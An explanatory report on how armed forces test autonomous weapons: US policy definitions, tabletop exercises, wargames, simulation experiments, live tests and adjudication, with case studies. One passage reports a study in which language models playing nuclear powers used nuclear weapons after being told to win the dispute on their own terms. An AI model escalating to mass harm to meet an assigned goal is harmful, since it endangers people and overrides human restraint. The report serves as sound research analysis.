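# Simulated military tests of autonomous systems: how they are designed and what their results mean

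## The kinds of simulated test and the questions each can answer

Armed forces test autonomous systems, such as drones that find their own targets, in several ways short of combat. Officers talk through a scenario around a table, teams play against each other in a wargame, engineers run software thousands of times, and crews fly real aircraft over a range with dummy weapons. Speakers and reporters tend to call any of these "a simulation" or "a test", but they produce very different evidence, so a reader needs to know which one took place to understand the result. In 2023, for example, news outlets reported that a drone had killed its operator in a simulation, when nobody had run such a simulation.

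### What the American rules define and require

International forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US military has had its own policy since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), binds the whole department and defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

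The directive's glossary has no entry for autonomy by itself. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines it to mean that people have delegated a task to a machine that can carry it out without external control. Artificial intelligence is one way to achieve autonomy. Testers distinguish the two because they can score an AI component, such as an image classifier, on its own, but they have to judge an autonomous system in the context of a mission.

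Under the directive, an armed drone that searches an area, recognises vehicles and needs an operator's approval before it fires is most likely a *semi-autonomous* weapon system, meaning one that should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The software may find, track, identify and rank the vehicles, and may time the shot, as long as the operator selects the targets. The drone stays semi-autonomous if the operator approves one particular truck, but probably not if the operator approves any truck of a certain model in a certain valley, because the department does not count a type of target as a specific group. A drone that fires unless the operator stops it is instead an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

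Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that writers routinely conflate these classes. Readers of a test report that mentions only "human oversight" cannot tell which class was tested. American policy has no general rule that a human must approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2023 revision, observed that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 text asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring approval of each shot.

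The testing rules apply to the example drone whichever class it belongs to. The Department of Defense requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic developmental and operational testing. Verification means checking that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. For a computer model, validation means checking how closely the model matches the real world for a stated use. These measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also show that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else breaks off or requests input from the operator, and that it is robust enough to limit failures and their consequences.

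Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, check repeatedly whether the system withstands cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms on new data. If the system changes after the initial operational test, testers must check again that critical safety features still work. For these checks, the directive expressly names modelling and simulation as a tool to use "whenever feasible".

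The directive does not attach a number to "sufficient confidence". It leaves the under secretary in charge of research and engineering to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. According to its glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not building a weapon that never engages a target. Testers therefore have to count missed targets as well as wrongful shots.

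Autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as certain systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attack. The example drone does not need this review if it is truly semi-autonomous. The Deputy Secretary may waive the review in urgent cases, but the waiver does not cover the section on testing.

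All this may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the "Secretary of War" 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive, with annual reviews after that. (The Department of Defense has also been called the Department of War since 2025, and official documents use both names.) CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

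### Five activities and one question

Suppose the drone has found a vehicle and requested approval, but the radio link drops before the answer arrives. What happens next?

In a *thought experiment*, someone reasons through a case without players, software or data. An engineer might notice that the written requirements forbid firing without approval but set no limit on how long an approval lasts. A drone that receives the approval ten minutes late, when a different vehicle has taken the first one's place, could then fire without breaking any rule. The person reasoning makes all the decisions, and the argument is the only record. This can be valuable because it shows that a failure is conceivable and that the specification may be incomplete. It gives no evidence that any drone has behaved this way, or of how often one would.

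In a *tabletop exercise*, a facilitator reads out the scenario as it unfolds, and an operator, a commander, a lawyer and an engineer each say what they would do. The operator might assume that the drone will go home when the link fails, while the engineer knows that it will circle and wait. The notes record statements, disagreements and gaps in procedure. They can support the conclusion that these participants, given this scenario, understood the system differently. They don't show what the participants would do at three in the morning with a target on the screen, or how the drone would behave, since someone at the table only said what it would do.

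In a *wargame*, the participants' decisions change what happens next. One team operates the drones and the other tries to defeat them. The opposing team learns about the approval step and jams the link just after each request; the drone team responds by moving its operators closer or asking for authority to approve targets in advance. An umpire's judgement, a rulebook or a computer model determines the result of each move, a procedure called adjudication. The record contains the moves, the rulings and, if the organisers are careful, the players' reasons. A wargame can show that an opponent has a workable way to exploit the delay, and that commanders under pressure may want to loosen human control. It cannot measure how reliable the drone is, because the game's designers set the drone's behaviour beforehand.

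In a *simulation experiment*, engineers run a computer model repeatedly under controlled conditions. They vary the terrain, the traffic on the road and the moment the link fails, and the computer logs every position, message and shot. Software makes the drone's decisions, and a simple model usually stands in for the operator. Suppose the drone fires on an outdated approval in 30 of 10,000 runs when approvals last ten minutes, and in none of 10,000 when they last thirty seconds. Nothing else differs between the two sets of runs, so the engineers can say that the shorter limit removes the failure *in the model*.

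How far that carries over to the aircraft depends partly on whether the aircraft's own software or a stand-in made the decisions. The Department of Defense guidebook lists "cognitive models", which are abstract representations of the autonomy under test, as one of the available tools. It also warns that manufacturers may withhold the real software unless the contract obliges them to supply it. Until someone has compared a stand-in with the real software, its test results describe only the stand-in.

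In a *live test*, the real drone flies over a range with an inert missile or a simulated warhead, and the engineers cut the link. The drone's own software and a real operator at a real console make the decisions. Telemetry, video and console logs record what happens. The testers can then say, for example, that this version of the drone held its fire on all twelve flights, in that week's weather and against that week's decoys. A live test gives more direct evidence about the machine than any other activity, but the evidence is narrow because the enemy was role-played and the software may have changed a month later.

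| Activity | Output | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Thought experiment | An argument | This failure is conceivable, or the specification has a gap |
| Tabletop exercise | Notes of what participants said they would do | These people saw these problems in this scenario |
| Wargame | Moves, rulings and players' reasons | Players facing an opponent found and chose this course under these rules |
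| Simulation experiment | Logs and counts from many runs | In this model, under these conditions, the behaviour occurs this often and changes with this factor |
| Live test | Telemetry, video and operator records | This version of the system did this under the conditions of the test |

The best type of test in the table depends on the question, and it is not always the live test. A wargame is a good way to find out how a clever enemy would use the approval delay, while twelve flights over a range reveal little about this. But wargames and discussions cannot satisfy a requirement to verify hardware and software, because they include neither.

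### Live, virtual and constructive simulation

Military testers classify simulations by which parts are real. In a live simulation, real people operate real systems, but the effects of weapons are simulated. The Department of Defense guidebook defines a virtual simulation as one in which real people operate simulated systems, and a constructive simulation as one in which simulated people operate simulated systems, often faster than real time. An operator at a console who approves or refuses requests from a computer-generated drone takes part in a virtual simulation, while the 10,000 runs with a modelled operator are constructive simulations.

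This scheme doesn't suit autonomous systems well, because it classifies tests by whether the people and equipment are real, and the software that makes their decisions may be real in all three settings. Testers can learn more about a drone's decisions from a constructive simulation that runs its actual flight code than from a live flight that uses substitute software.

Testers also mix the types. A real drone may fly over an empty range while a computer feeds imaginary vehicles into its sensors and a crew in a simulator flies a second drone alongside. The guidebook recommends such combinations for encounters that are large, complex or too risky to stage in full. They make reports harder to interpret, because a drone reported to have "engaged twelve vehicles in flight" may have engaged vehicles that existed only as data. The flight is then evidence about the airframe, the link and the software's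 timing, but the evidence about target recognition depends on the quality of the generated images.

In the guidebook, "human-in-the-loop testing" means that a person interacts with the autonomy in a virtual world during the test. The term doesn't imply that the finished weapon will need a person's approval to fire.

### Developmental and operational testing

Tests also differ in purpose. *Developmental* testing helps engineers build the system and find out whether it meets its technical requirements. Under Department policy, it begins while officials are still writing those requirements, so that somebody can object if one of them is impossible to measure. *Operational* testing examines whether the system is effective and suitable when its users operate it in realistic conditions that include an enemy. For the example drone, a developmental test might measure how quickly the software detects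 a lost link and check whether the weapon stays locked. In an operational test, an ordinary unit would use the drone on a mission while testers jammed its radios and observed whether the crew still hit the right vehicles and refused to attack the wrong ones.

Both can use simulation and live trials, so an operational test is not necessarily a live one. The guidebook recommends that the department replace its old sequence of separate stages with overlapping, repeated testing. Its reason is that testers can hardly examine an autonomous system properly unless its designers have built in the means to do so from the start.

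Responsibility for developmental and operational testing is shifting. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a new portfolio manager for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems grow and which the department cuts. This standard is demanding in one respect, because a system cannot meet it through paperwork alone. But a competition or an exercise usually offers few repetitions, which makes it a poor way to find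 uncommon failures.

### Why testers simulate at all

Simulation lets a team test how a missile-armed drone handles a late approval, for example, without endangering people or expensive aircraft. It also reduces the need for physical prototypes, although the Department of Defense guidebook warns of high initial spending on models, infrastructure and staff. Simulation also helps with secrecy, because it exposes less of a new system than an open-air trial does.

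Rare events are a stronger reason to use simulation. If a late approval leads to a wrong shot once in 10,000 engagements, a hundred live trials have about a one per cent chance of showing it at least once. In a simulation, engineers can start every run with the link already failing. The guidebook, drawing on a 2023 declaration on military AI that 58 countries have endorsed, similarly says that testers should thoroughly examine the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones.

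Simulation can also cover far more situations than live testing. Suppose that ten conditions affect the drone, among them light, weather, terrain, traffic and jamming, and that each can take four values, giving 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Trying each combination once would take about 287 years at ten live flights a day, but about a week on a hundred computers that each finish one run a minute. With a simpler machine, engineers might test a few combinations and infer the rest, but according to the guidebook, software whose inner workings testers cannot inspect may perform in unknown ways in any scenario they have not tried.

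Simulations can't always be sped up, because some decision software works properly only in real time and hurrying it makes the simulation less realistic. There is also what engineers call the reality gap, the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour in the physical world. The guidebook lists simplified assumptions, scarce data and the danger of relying on the results too much among simulation's drawbacks. That list is a better guide than its claim elsewhere that simulation "ensures comprehensive testing" across all operational conditions and edge cases, because a simulation contains only the conditions that somebody built into it. If nobody thought of late approvals, a million runs will not include one. Partly for this reason, the department requires its staff to validate any model that supports a decision and to obtain official accreditation of that model for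 the specific use.

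## How wargames represent an autonomous system

A wargame, like any simulation, includes only the version of an autonomous system that its designers put into it. Often that version is a paragraph in a briefing or a line in a rulebook, and people make all the decisions. A wargame therefore mainly produces evidence about people, and whether it also produces evidence about the weapon depends on its design.

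### From the sponsor's question to the debrief

Design starts with a question from whoever commissions the game. Suppose an air force is worried about a missile-armed drone that asks for approval and may receive it late. A good question is what commanders will do once they know that approvals arrive late, because players can answer it through their decisions. No player's decision can show whether the drone is safe. A question's wording can also presuppose part of the answer. In 2023 the Mitchell Institute, an American aerospace think tank, ran a game on collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fight alongside crewed ones. The sample questions in the institute's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Operations* (2024) include one about the "most significant advantages" of using them. Players can answer that well without telling the sponsor whether the money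 would be better spent elsewhere.

The *scenario* has to lead players to the decision the sponsor cares about. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, wanted to know how officers respond when an enemy shoots down a drone, so he wrote a crisis between two invented states, Dakastan and Katunia. Using invented states let officers play without revealing classified information. But players may take such a game lightly or try to guess which real country is meant, and he tried to prevent this by providing background material on each state's forces, politics and partners.

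Designers then assign *roles*. Lin-Greenberg's teams acted as planning cells at an American air operations centre and advised a senior commander. A role may come with a goal, or players may choose their own, and the goal can matter more than the weapons. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers, both played by language models. The two sides avoided war, even after the designers gave one of them extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the designers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and do not claim to have isolated the cause.

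Designers then decide what information each player receives. If the briefing states that the drone's approvals stay valid for ten minutes, the game tests how people manage a known flaw. If the briefing omits this fact, the game tests whether they discover the flaw in time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment based on this choice. In crisis games in early 2023, researchers varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security.

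Designers can leave the *permitted moves* open or list them. Lin-Greenberg's teams wrote their own plans, while the Mitchell Institute's players picked aircraft from lists. Open moves can surprise the designers but are harder to compare. Players have to accept the rules in both cases. The Hoover Institution (2023) asked players in a US-China crisis game to respect its structure even where it seemed "counterintuitive or unrealistic at times". A game can hardly run without such a request, but it also means that players are supposed to continue even when they know a drone would never behave as the rules require.

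*Turn length* causes a problem specific to autonomous systems. Lin-Greenberg gave his teams 30 minutes for a single crisis. The Mitchell Institute asked for one plan for the first two days of a war and another for the next two weeks. Software that makes ten decisions a second would make more than 1.7 million in two days. No player can follow that many, so someone has to reduce them to a rule or an umpire's ruling, and players learn how fast the machine is from a report of what has already happened. Umpires or combat models then decide the results of the players' moves.

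The *record* should include the discussion as well as the final plan. The final plan alone doesn't show whether a team held back because it distrusted the drone or because it forgot it had one. Lin-Greenberg assigned a note-taker to every team. Since note-takers choose what to write down, he also had them lead a group interview after play, called a *debrief*, in which they asked every team the same questions. A debrief also lets players say that the rules pushed them into a choice.

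### Exploratory and analytic games

An *exploratory* game is meant to find possibilities that nobody has listed yet. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the wargame designer Yuna Wong recalls a remark by Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate who ran wargames at RAND, that people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, however intelligent they are. The organisers of "Game of Drones", described in CNAS's *Proliferated Drones*, for example, wanted to see how various actors might use drones, whether that use would differ from ordinary airpower, and how others would respond. Designers of such games can leave moves open and improvise, and a single unexpected move may make the whole day worthwhile.

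An *analytic* game tests a specific hypothesis. The designers change one factor, keep everything else the same and repeat the game with different players. For the example drone, they could tell half the teams that approvals last ten minutes and the other half that they last thirty seconds, then count how many teams in each group ask to approve targets in advance. Most wargames cannot support such a comparison because, as Lin-Greenberg points out, their designers give all the players the same information at the same time. This control makes the game narrower, because an umpire cannot improvise a complication for one team without spoiling the comparison with the others.

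Exploratory games can suggest hypotheses for analytic games to test, but they can't replace them. If one team in one exploratory game loosens its control over the drone, the sponsor learns that the temptation exists, but not how common it is or whether the late approvals caused it.

### Four ways to put a machine in a game

The simplest method is to write down an assumption about how the system performs. Designers might state in the briefing that a drone finds nine vehicles in ten and returns home if it loses its link, and players plan accordingly. Designers can introduce whole fleets this way. Breaking Defense describes a tabletop exercise on a South China Sea crisis in which both superpowers deployed large forces of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft, some under remote control and some run by AI. Written assumptions take little effort and let players think about weapons that do not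 exist yet, but the game does not test them, so players would not discover that the drone really finds only five vehicles in ten.

Alternatively, a person can play the machine. An engineer sits apart with the drone's instructions and announces what it does. This helps reveal ambiguities in the instructions, because the engineer has to ask what they mean. But the engineer is told "a truck has stopped at the bridge", whereas a drone receives pixels and may mistake the truck for something else. The engineer also has common sense, and most people would hesitate to fire on a school bus even if the instructions allowed it. The game therefore leaves out errors of perception and the drone's literal execution of its instructions, which may be what the sponsor fears.

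Using fixed rules for a machine's behaviour removes the engineer's discretion. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop wargame about small American and Russian ground units. They rewrote its rules and engagement statistics to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Every player faced the same machine behaviour, which makes the games comparable. In the journal version, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2024) explain that they based the rules partly on the US Army's evolving plans for robotic vehicles. A win for these vehicles would show that machines built to those plans could be useful if they worked as planned. Fixed rules also cannot produce a malfunction that their writers did not think of.

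Finally, designers can use actual software. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a study by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, AI software made recommendations in a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis, alongside a human team playing the US National Security Council. The human team threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and sent escorts with merchant ships through the strait. The software's advice was more reactive and defensive. Of the four methods, only this one can reveal something new about a machine, because the output comes from real software. But the software was advising on a crisis written for a game, so the results do not show how it would handle live intelligence or how a later version would behave. Testing a drone's flight software this way would also require simulated sensor data, which would make the game partly a simulation experiment. Ankit Panda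 and Andrew Reddie argue in *War on the Rocks* that when a language model plays a side, the game yields data on the model rather than human behaviour.

Designers can combine these methods. For instance, they can take the drone's range from a briefing, use a dice table for its accuracy and have an engineer make its decisions. Readers can't tell from the label "wargame with autonomous systems" which methods a game used.

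### RAND's game of escalation at machine speed

Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American military, used a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It was set in a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. In an interview, Wong described the question as whether decisions made at machine speed can make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

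Players switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve, using a technical setting as a kind of threat. Exploratory games are meant to uncover possibilities like this, which a designer could easily have missed. It is less clear whether the signal would work outside the game, because a rival would have to notice the change, and software settings are hard to observe from a distance.

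Wong says the team had speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting in the game escalated until people died, and she remembers that "it was a different game after that".

RAND also reports, as an insight from play, that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong says that the machines in the scenario escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. The systems belonged to an imagined future, so somebody had to decide, before or during play, how quickly they would react and to what. The game could show that players struggled to regain control given those reactions, but not whether real systems would react that way.

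In its summary, RAND calls the work exploratory and is fairly careful to separate the game's insights from wider implications for deterrence. The implications include the expectation that machines will be poor at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND also recommends running more games and evaluating how escalatory each new system is.

### Lin-Greenberg's comparison of a lost drone and a lost crew

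RAND's players behaved differently once people had died, but a single exploratory game cannot show whether the deaths or earlier events caused the change. Lin-Greenberg's design can come closer to isolating the effect of deaths. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, to seven teams. Four teams read that Katunia had shot down an unarmed American MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it had shot down a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance aircraft, killing the four people aboard. The scenario was otherwise identical. No opposing team took part, which made the crisis less realistic but meant he did not have to judge the outcome of a fight.

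All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and one of their members joked about sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel on one of the teams that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off", and two of those three teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

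The players' discussions fit the theory less well than their plans did. Lin-Greenberg had expected the drone teams to worry little about looking weak, but they worried about it a good deal, and several players argued that doing nothing would invite further attacks. The teams held back because they thought a strike might start a war, and they did not think a Predator was worth fighting a war over.

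The split between the teams could be due to chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever version they read, a random draw would give the crewed version to exactly those three once in 35 times, because there are 35 ways to choose three teams from seven. This suggests that the version mattered, but Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from seven games. He also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose one of five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they too favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

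The survey also addressed a weakness in the games, whose two versions differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. The MC-12's crew died, and the aircraft cost about four times as much as the Predator. In the survey, Lin-Greenberg varied whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Officers supported stronger retaliation for a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived. As for cost, he reports that teams that lost a crew did not mention money when they discussed their losses.

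The aircraft in these games was remotely piloted, not autonomous, and had already been destroyed when play began. The scenario also specified that it was unarmed and had been flying in an ally's airspace. The games therefore could not show whether an autonomous aircraft might stray across the border, whether officers would be as calm about losing one that had fired first, or whether drones make crises more frequent. Lin-Greenberg reports a separate wargame suggesting that states may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. In a talk summarised in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he argued that drones also make leaders more willing to start confrontations, so that conflicts become more frequent but generally less intense.

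### The Mitchell Institute's ten aircraft

The Mitchell Institute's game had a more practical purpose. *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare* (Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman, 2024) describes how three "blue" teams of operators, engineers and technologists from the US Air Force and the defence industry planned air operations in a war over Taiwan in 2030. A "red" team played the Chinese military and looked for countermeasures. The blue teams could choose crewed fighters, existing Reaper drones and ten notional uncrewed aircraft, which experts had outlined at an earlier Mitchell game in 2022. Each notional aircraft had a stated mission, range and weapons load, and estimated costs ran from $2 million to more than $40 million per aircraft.

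All three teams decided to send large numbers of uncrewed aircraft ahead of the crewed ones. The team that had to clear the sky of Chinese fighters planned to open with 110 small missile carriers, called CCA-5, and 30 stealthy electronic-warfare aircraft. These would draw fire, confuse the defenders and make them reveal their positions before F-22 and F-35 fighters followed. Gunzinger and colleagues say the most important insight from the game was that all three teams wanted to disrupt the defences first.

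The agreement is some evidence, because the teams planned independently and had different missions. But they all worked from the same list of aircraft, and the organisers had told them to consider how uncrewed aircraft could fill gaps in the force. No team had to plan the same mission without uncrewed aircraft, so the game has no comparison that could show how much they added.

Gunzinger and colleagues state that the reported insights rest on the planning teams' choices. Choosing a tactic shows that experienced people expect it to work. Yet they also write that the uncrewed screens "increased the probability" that crewed aircraft would complete their missions and return, which sounds like a measured effect. Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise wrote in a headline for its *Mitchell wargames* coverage that wargames "show" the uncrewed aircraft could have a huge influence in a Pacific war.

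The aircraft's performance was an input to the wargame, and the inputs were not entirely consistent. The list of designs gives the CCA-5 two air-to-air weapons, but an illustration of the opening attack gives it three. For 110 aircraft, that is the difference between 220 missiles and 330. The plan to exhaust Chinese defences with cheap aircraft depends on a more important assumption, that the enemy cannot reliably tell how an uncrewed aircraft is equipped and so must treat every one as a threat. The wargame could not test this assumption because its aircraft and radars were imaginary.

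Players also had to assume how well the autonomy worked. One team planned for human controllers to review sensor data before clearing an aircraft to strike in the opening attack. Gunzinger and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop" supervision, although a weapon that waits for clearance on a particular target seems closer to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class. The team also discussed letting the aircraft search on their own until they found a target or were shot down. Another team debated whether constant human control would be practical under jamming, and some participants thought it would be too expensive to make every aircraft highly autonomous. Gunzinger and colleagues report the observation that upgrades to autonomy should be quick and cheap because they involve memory, processing power and software, but elsewhere they warn that aircraft able to lead an attack will probably need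 costlier autonomy. Neither statement is a result of the game, because players did not have to produce working software.

The planning exposed practical problems. One team wanted the CCA-5's range extended from about 650 nautical miles to 1,000, so that its launch aircraft could stay farther from danger or the CCA-5 could loiter longer. Another realised that scattering aircraft over small islands would protect them from missile attack but require more people and supplies. The Mitchell Institute (2024) examined logistics the following July in a separate tabletop exercise with over 60 participants.

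Many of the people involved had a professional interest in the subject. Some players came from industry, and the Mitchell Institute's launch event featured executives from Kratos and General Atomics, which both build uncrewed aircraft. The institute has a policy of not advocating for particular companies or proprietary systems. Still, the group unanimously concluded that the Air Force needs uncrewed aircraft in addition to its fighters, not as replacements for any of them, and a reader may want to see the same question put to people with less at stake.

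### Whether games can show cause and effect

Wargamers disagree about whether their games can support causal claims. RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016) argues that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because it has too many variables to isolate a causal mechanism and nobody can be confident that what happens in a game would happen in reality. Designing a game may still improve a theory, because the designer has to decide exactly what counts as a threat and how fast people react to it.

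League and Dawson list some of the variables in a wargame. Players bring biases from their careers, their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and umpires and rules also influence the game. Players are also inclined to act, because they have given up a day to play and want to do something. League and Dawson argue that accounting for all of this would take more experiments with human players than even a well-funded programme could run. They found that most of the self-described analytic games they reviewed had too few baseline runs and did not adequately quantify statistical significance.

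Other researchers regard these as faults of current practice that better design can reduce. Reddie and Beth Goldblum, in Lawfare, agree that most wargames are unsuited to causal questions but write that wargamers "can and should do better". Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) propose borrowing repetition, control and attention to generalisability from experimental science, and complain that wargaming's "guild-like communities" have often resisted such methods. Random assignment is the strongest tool available here. It prevents differences between players from varying systematically with the version of the game they play, though it does not remove those differences.

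Lin-Greenberg adds that the alternatives to wargames are poor. New weapons have short histories, governments classify much of the data, and nobody can observe the same crisis both with and without a drone. He opens his paper with two incidents that approximate this comparison. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The incidents fit his theory, but the second was also Turkey's second shootdown in two months, which might have angered Russia even if the jet had been uncrewed.

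Banks observes in *Admitting What we Know…* that wargamers officially claim only modest uses for games, such as evaluating decisions and generating insights. Their reports nevertheless describe causal processes, and these are often the most compelling findings. If so, avoiding the word "cause" will not stop sponsors from drawing causal conclusions.

CNA's *Wargame for Better Solutions, Not Better Wargames* (2021) objects to the preoccupation with method. It argues that sponsors want solutions, that extra layers of quality control do not provide them, and that a game succeeds if it gives "a window into a useful reality". But sponsors would struggle to tell whether a game had done so, because a vivid game built on the wrong missile range is just as persuasive as one built on the right range. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that the Department of Defense lacks even basic case studies of why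 some countries learned from their wargames and others did not.

Lin-Greenberg's games give reasonable, though limited, evidence that reading about a lost drone instead of a dead crew led his teams to respond more mildly. We would need evidence from real crises to conclude that governments would show the same restraint. Games about autonomous weapons are also limited in what they can test. Unless a game includes the actual software, its designers can vary only what players believe about the machine.

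## How the outcome of a simulated fight is decided

A team in a wargame can send forty drones against four warships, but adjudication determines how many ships sink. Every later move builds on that result, so if it is wrong, the players may respond sensibly to a battle that could never have happened.

### Umpires, tables and models

Expert umpires are the most flexible adjudicators. They can rule on a move the rulebook doesn't cover, such as a team disguising its drones as the enemy's, and explain the ruling. Thomas Lawhead, a US Air Force official responsible for strategy and requirements, described the usual practice as "a bunch of dudes and dudettes sitting around a table after each move" (Heckmann, 2026, *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*).

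Two umpires may rule differently on the same attack, though, and the same umpire may rule differently at different times. Most of their experience comes from crewed aircraft and existing missiles, so they have to judge a swarm of drones by analogy. They also tend to know what the organisers have planned for the next day, which makes it awkward to rule that the fleet has been sunk on the first. Lawhead's own complaint was that weeks of play yield a "Monte Carlo" of one. A Monte Carlo analysis runs a model many times with random variation to show the spread of results, which a single game can't show.

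Designers who use fixed tables and dice set the odds before play. A rule might say that a drone hits a truck on a roll of four or more, which is a one-in-two chance. Every team faces the same odds and can check them. But the designers have to guess the odds for weapons that have never fought, and readers can mistake a printed guess for a measurement. If four drones attack at one-in-two odds, all four will miss in one game out of sixteen, and a sponsor who sees only that game may conclude that the drones don't work. Designers can use the average result instead, but this hides the chance that every drone misses.

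Computer models calculate the outcome of each engagement from ranges, speeds, sensors and probabilities. They can process thousands of engagements and log every one. Their inputs may be the same guesses that a designer would otherwise have printed in a table, but hidden from the players. Programmers also leave things out, or link two models so badly that a missile in one cannot hit an aircraft in the other. Players who would argue with an umpire may accept the same ruling from a computer. Even a model that simulates a missile's flight correctly needs an assumption about whether the drone's software would have fired it.

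### The salvo equation

Naval analysts use a simple model, the salvo equation, for missile attacks on ships:

ships lost = (attackers × hits each would score − defenders × interceptions each) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

The number of ships disabled cannot fall below zero or exceed the number present. Suppose 40 drones attack 4 ships, and two hits disable a ship. If the ships did not defend themselves, each drone would score 0.5 hits on average, for a total of 20. If each ship intercepts three drones that would otherwise have hit, the fleet stops 12 hits, and the other 8 disable all four ships. If each ship intercepts four, 4 hits get through and disable two ships. If each ship intercepts five, no hits get through.

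The number of hits per drone depends largely on the drone's autonomy, meaning whether it can find the ships, tell a destroyer from a tanker and keep going when the enemy jams its link. Small changes in this number affect the outcome as much as changes to the defences do.

| Hits each drone would score | Ships lost at 3 interceptions per ship | At 4 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
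| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the attacking team can choose between one wave of 40 drones and two waves of 20, and each surviving ship can make four interceptions against every wave. At 0.5 hits per drone, the single wave disables two ships and the two smaller waves disable none. At 0.4, neither plan disables any ship. If the designers assume that every drone hits, both plans disable all four. In the last two cases, the designers' assumption about hits per drone determines the result whichever plan the attackers choose, so a debrief about the attackers' tactics would miss the reason for it.

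A *sensitivity analysis* exposes this by recalculating the outcome while varying the inputs across the range that experts consider plausible, as in the table. If the losses run from none to four within that range, the game can support the claim that drones beat warships only under stated conditions, and the sponsor learns which number testers should measure. Only validation against live tests can show which value is right.

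Varying the inputs does not test whether the equation has the right form. Eight hits disable four ships only if exactly two land on each. If the hits fell on the ships at random, that would happen in about 4 per cent of attacks, and the average loss would be about 2.5 ships. Drones that divided the targets among themselves could do better than chance. The equation therefore assumes that the drones coordinate perfectly, which may be the ability the sponsor wants to examine.

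### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-documented dispute over adjudication concerns a U.S. exercise that tested new ways of commanding forces, not autonomous weapons. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise, the command's largest joint experiment, which involved over 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined live and computer-simulated forces. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for how a joint task force should fight.

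Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing Red force in a war game about a fictional Gulf crisis set in 2007. He recorded his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for this document and then declassified part of it, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024). Until then, outsiders relied heavily on leaks. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) noted that officials had not released details of the game.

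Blue, the American side, had sent Red a list of demands with a deadline of 27 July. Red's commander, Van Riper, concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first with ships, aircraft and missiles. According to the National Security Archive, the simulated battle group was defeated in ten minutes. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare then judged which ships the hits would have destroyed or put out of action. The control group, which ran the exercise, overruled him and counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper's report attributes that figure to the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF [joint task force] to continue the exercise".

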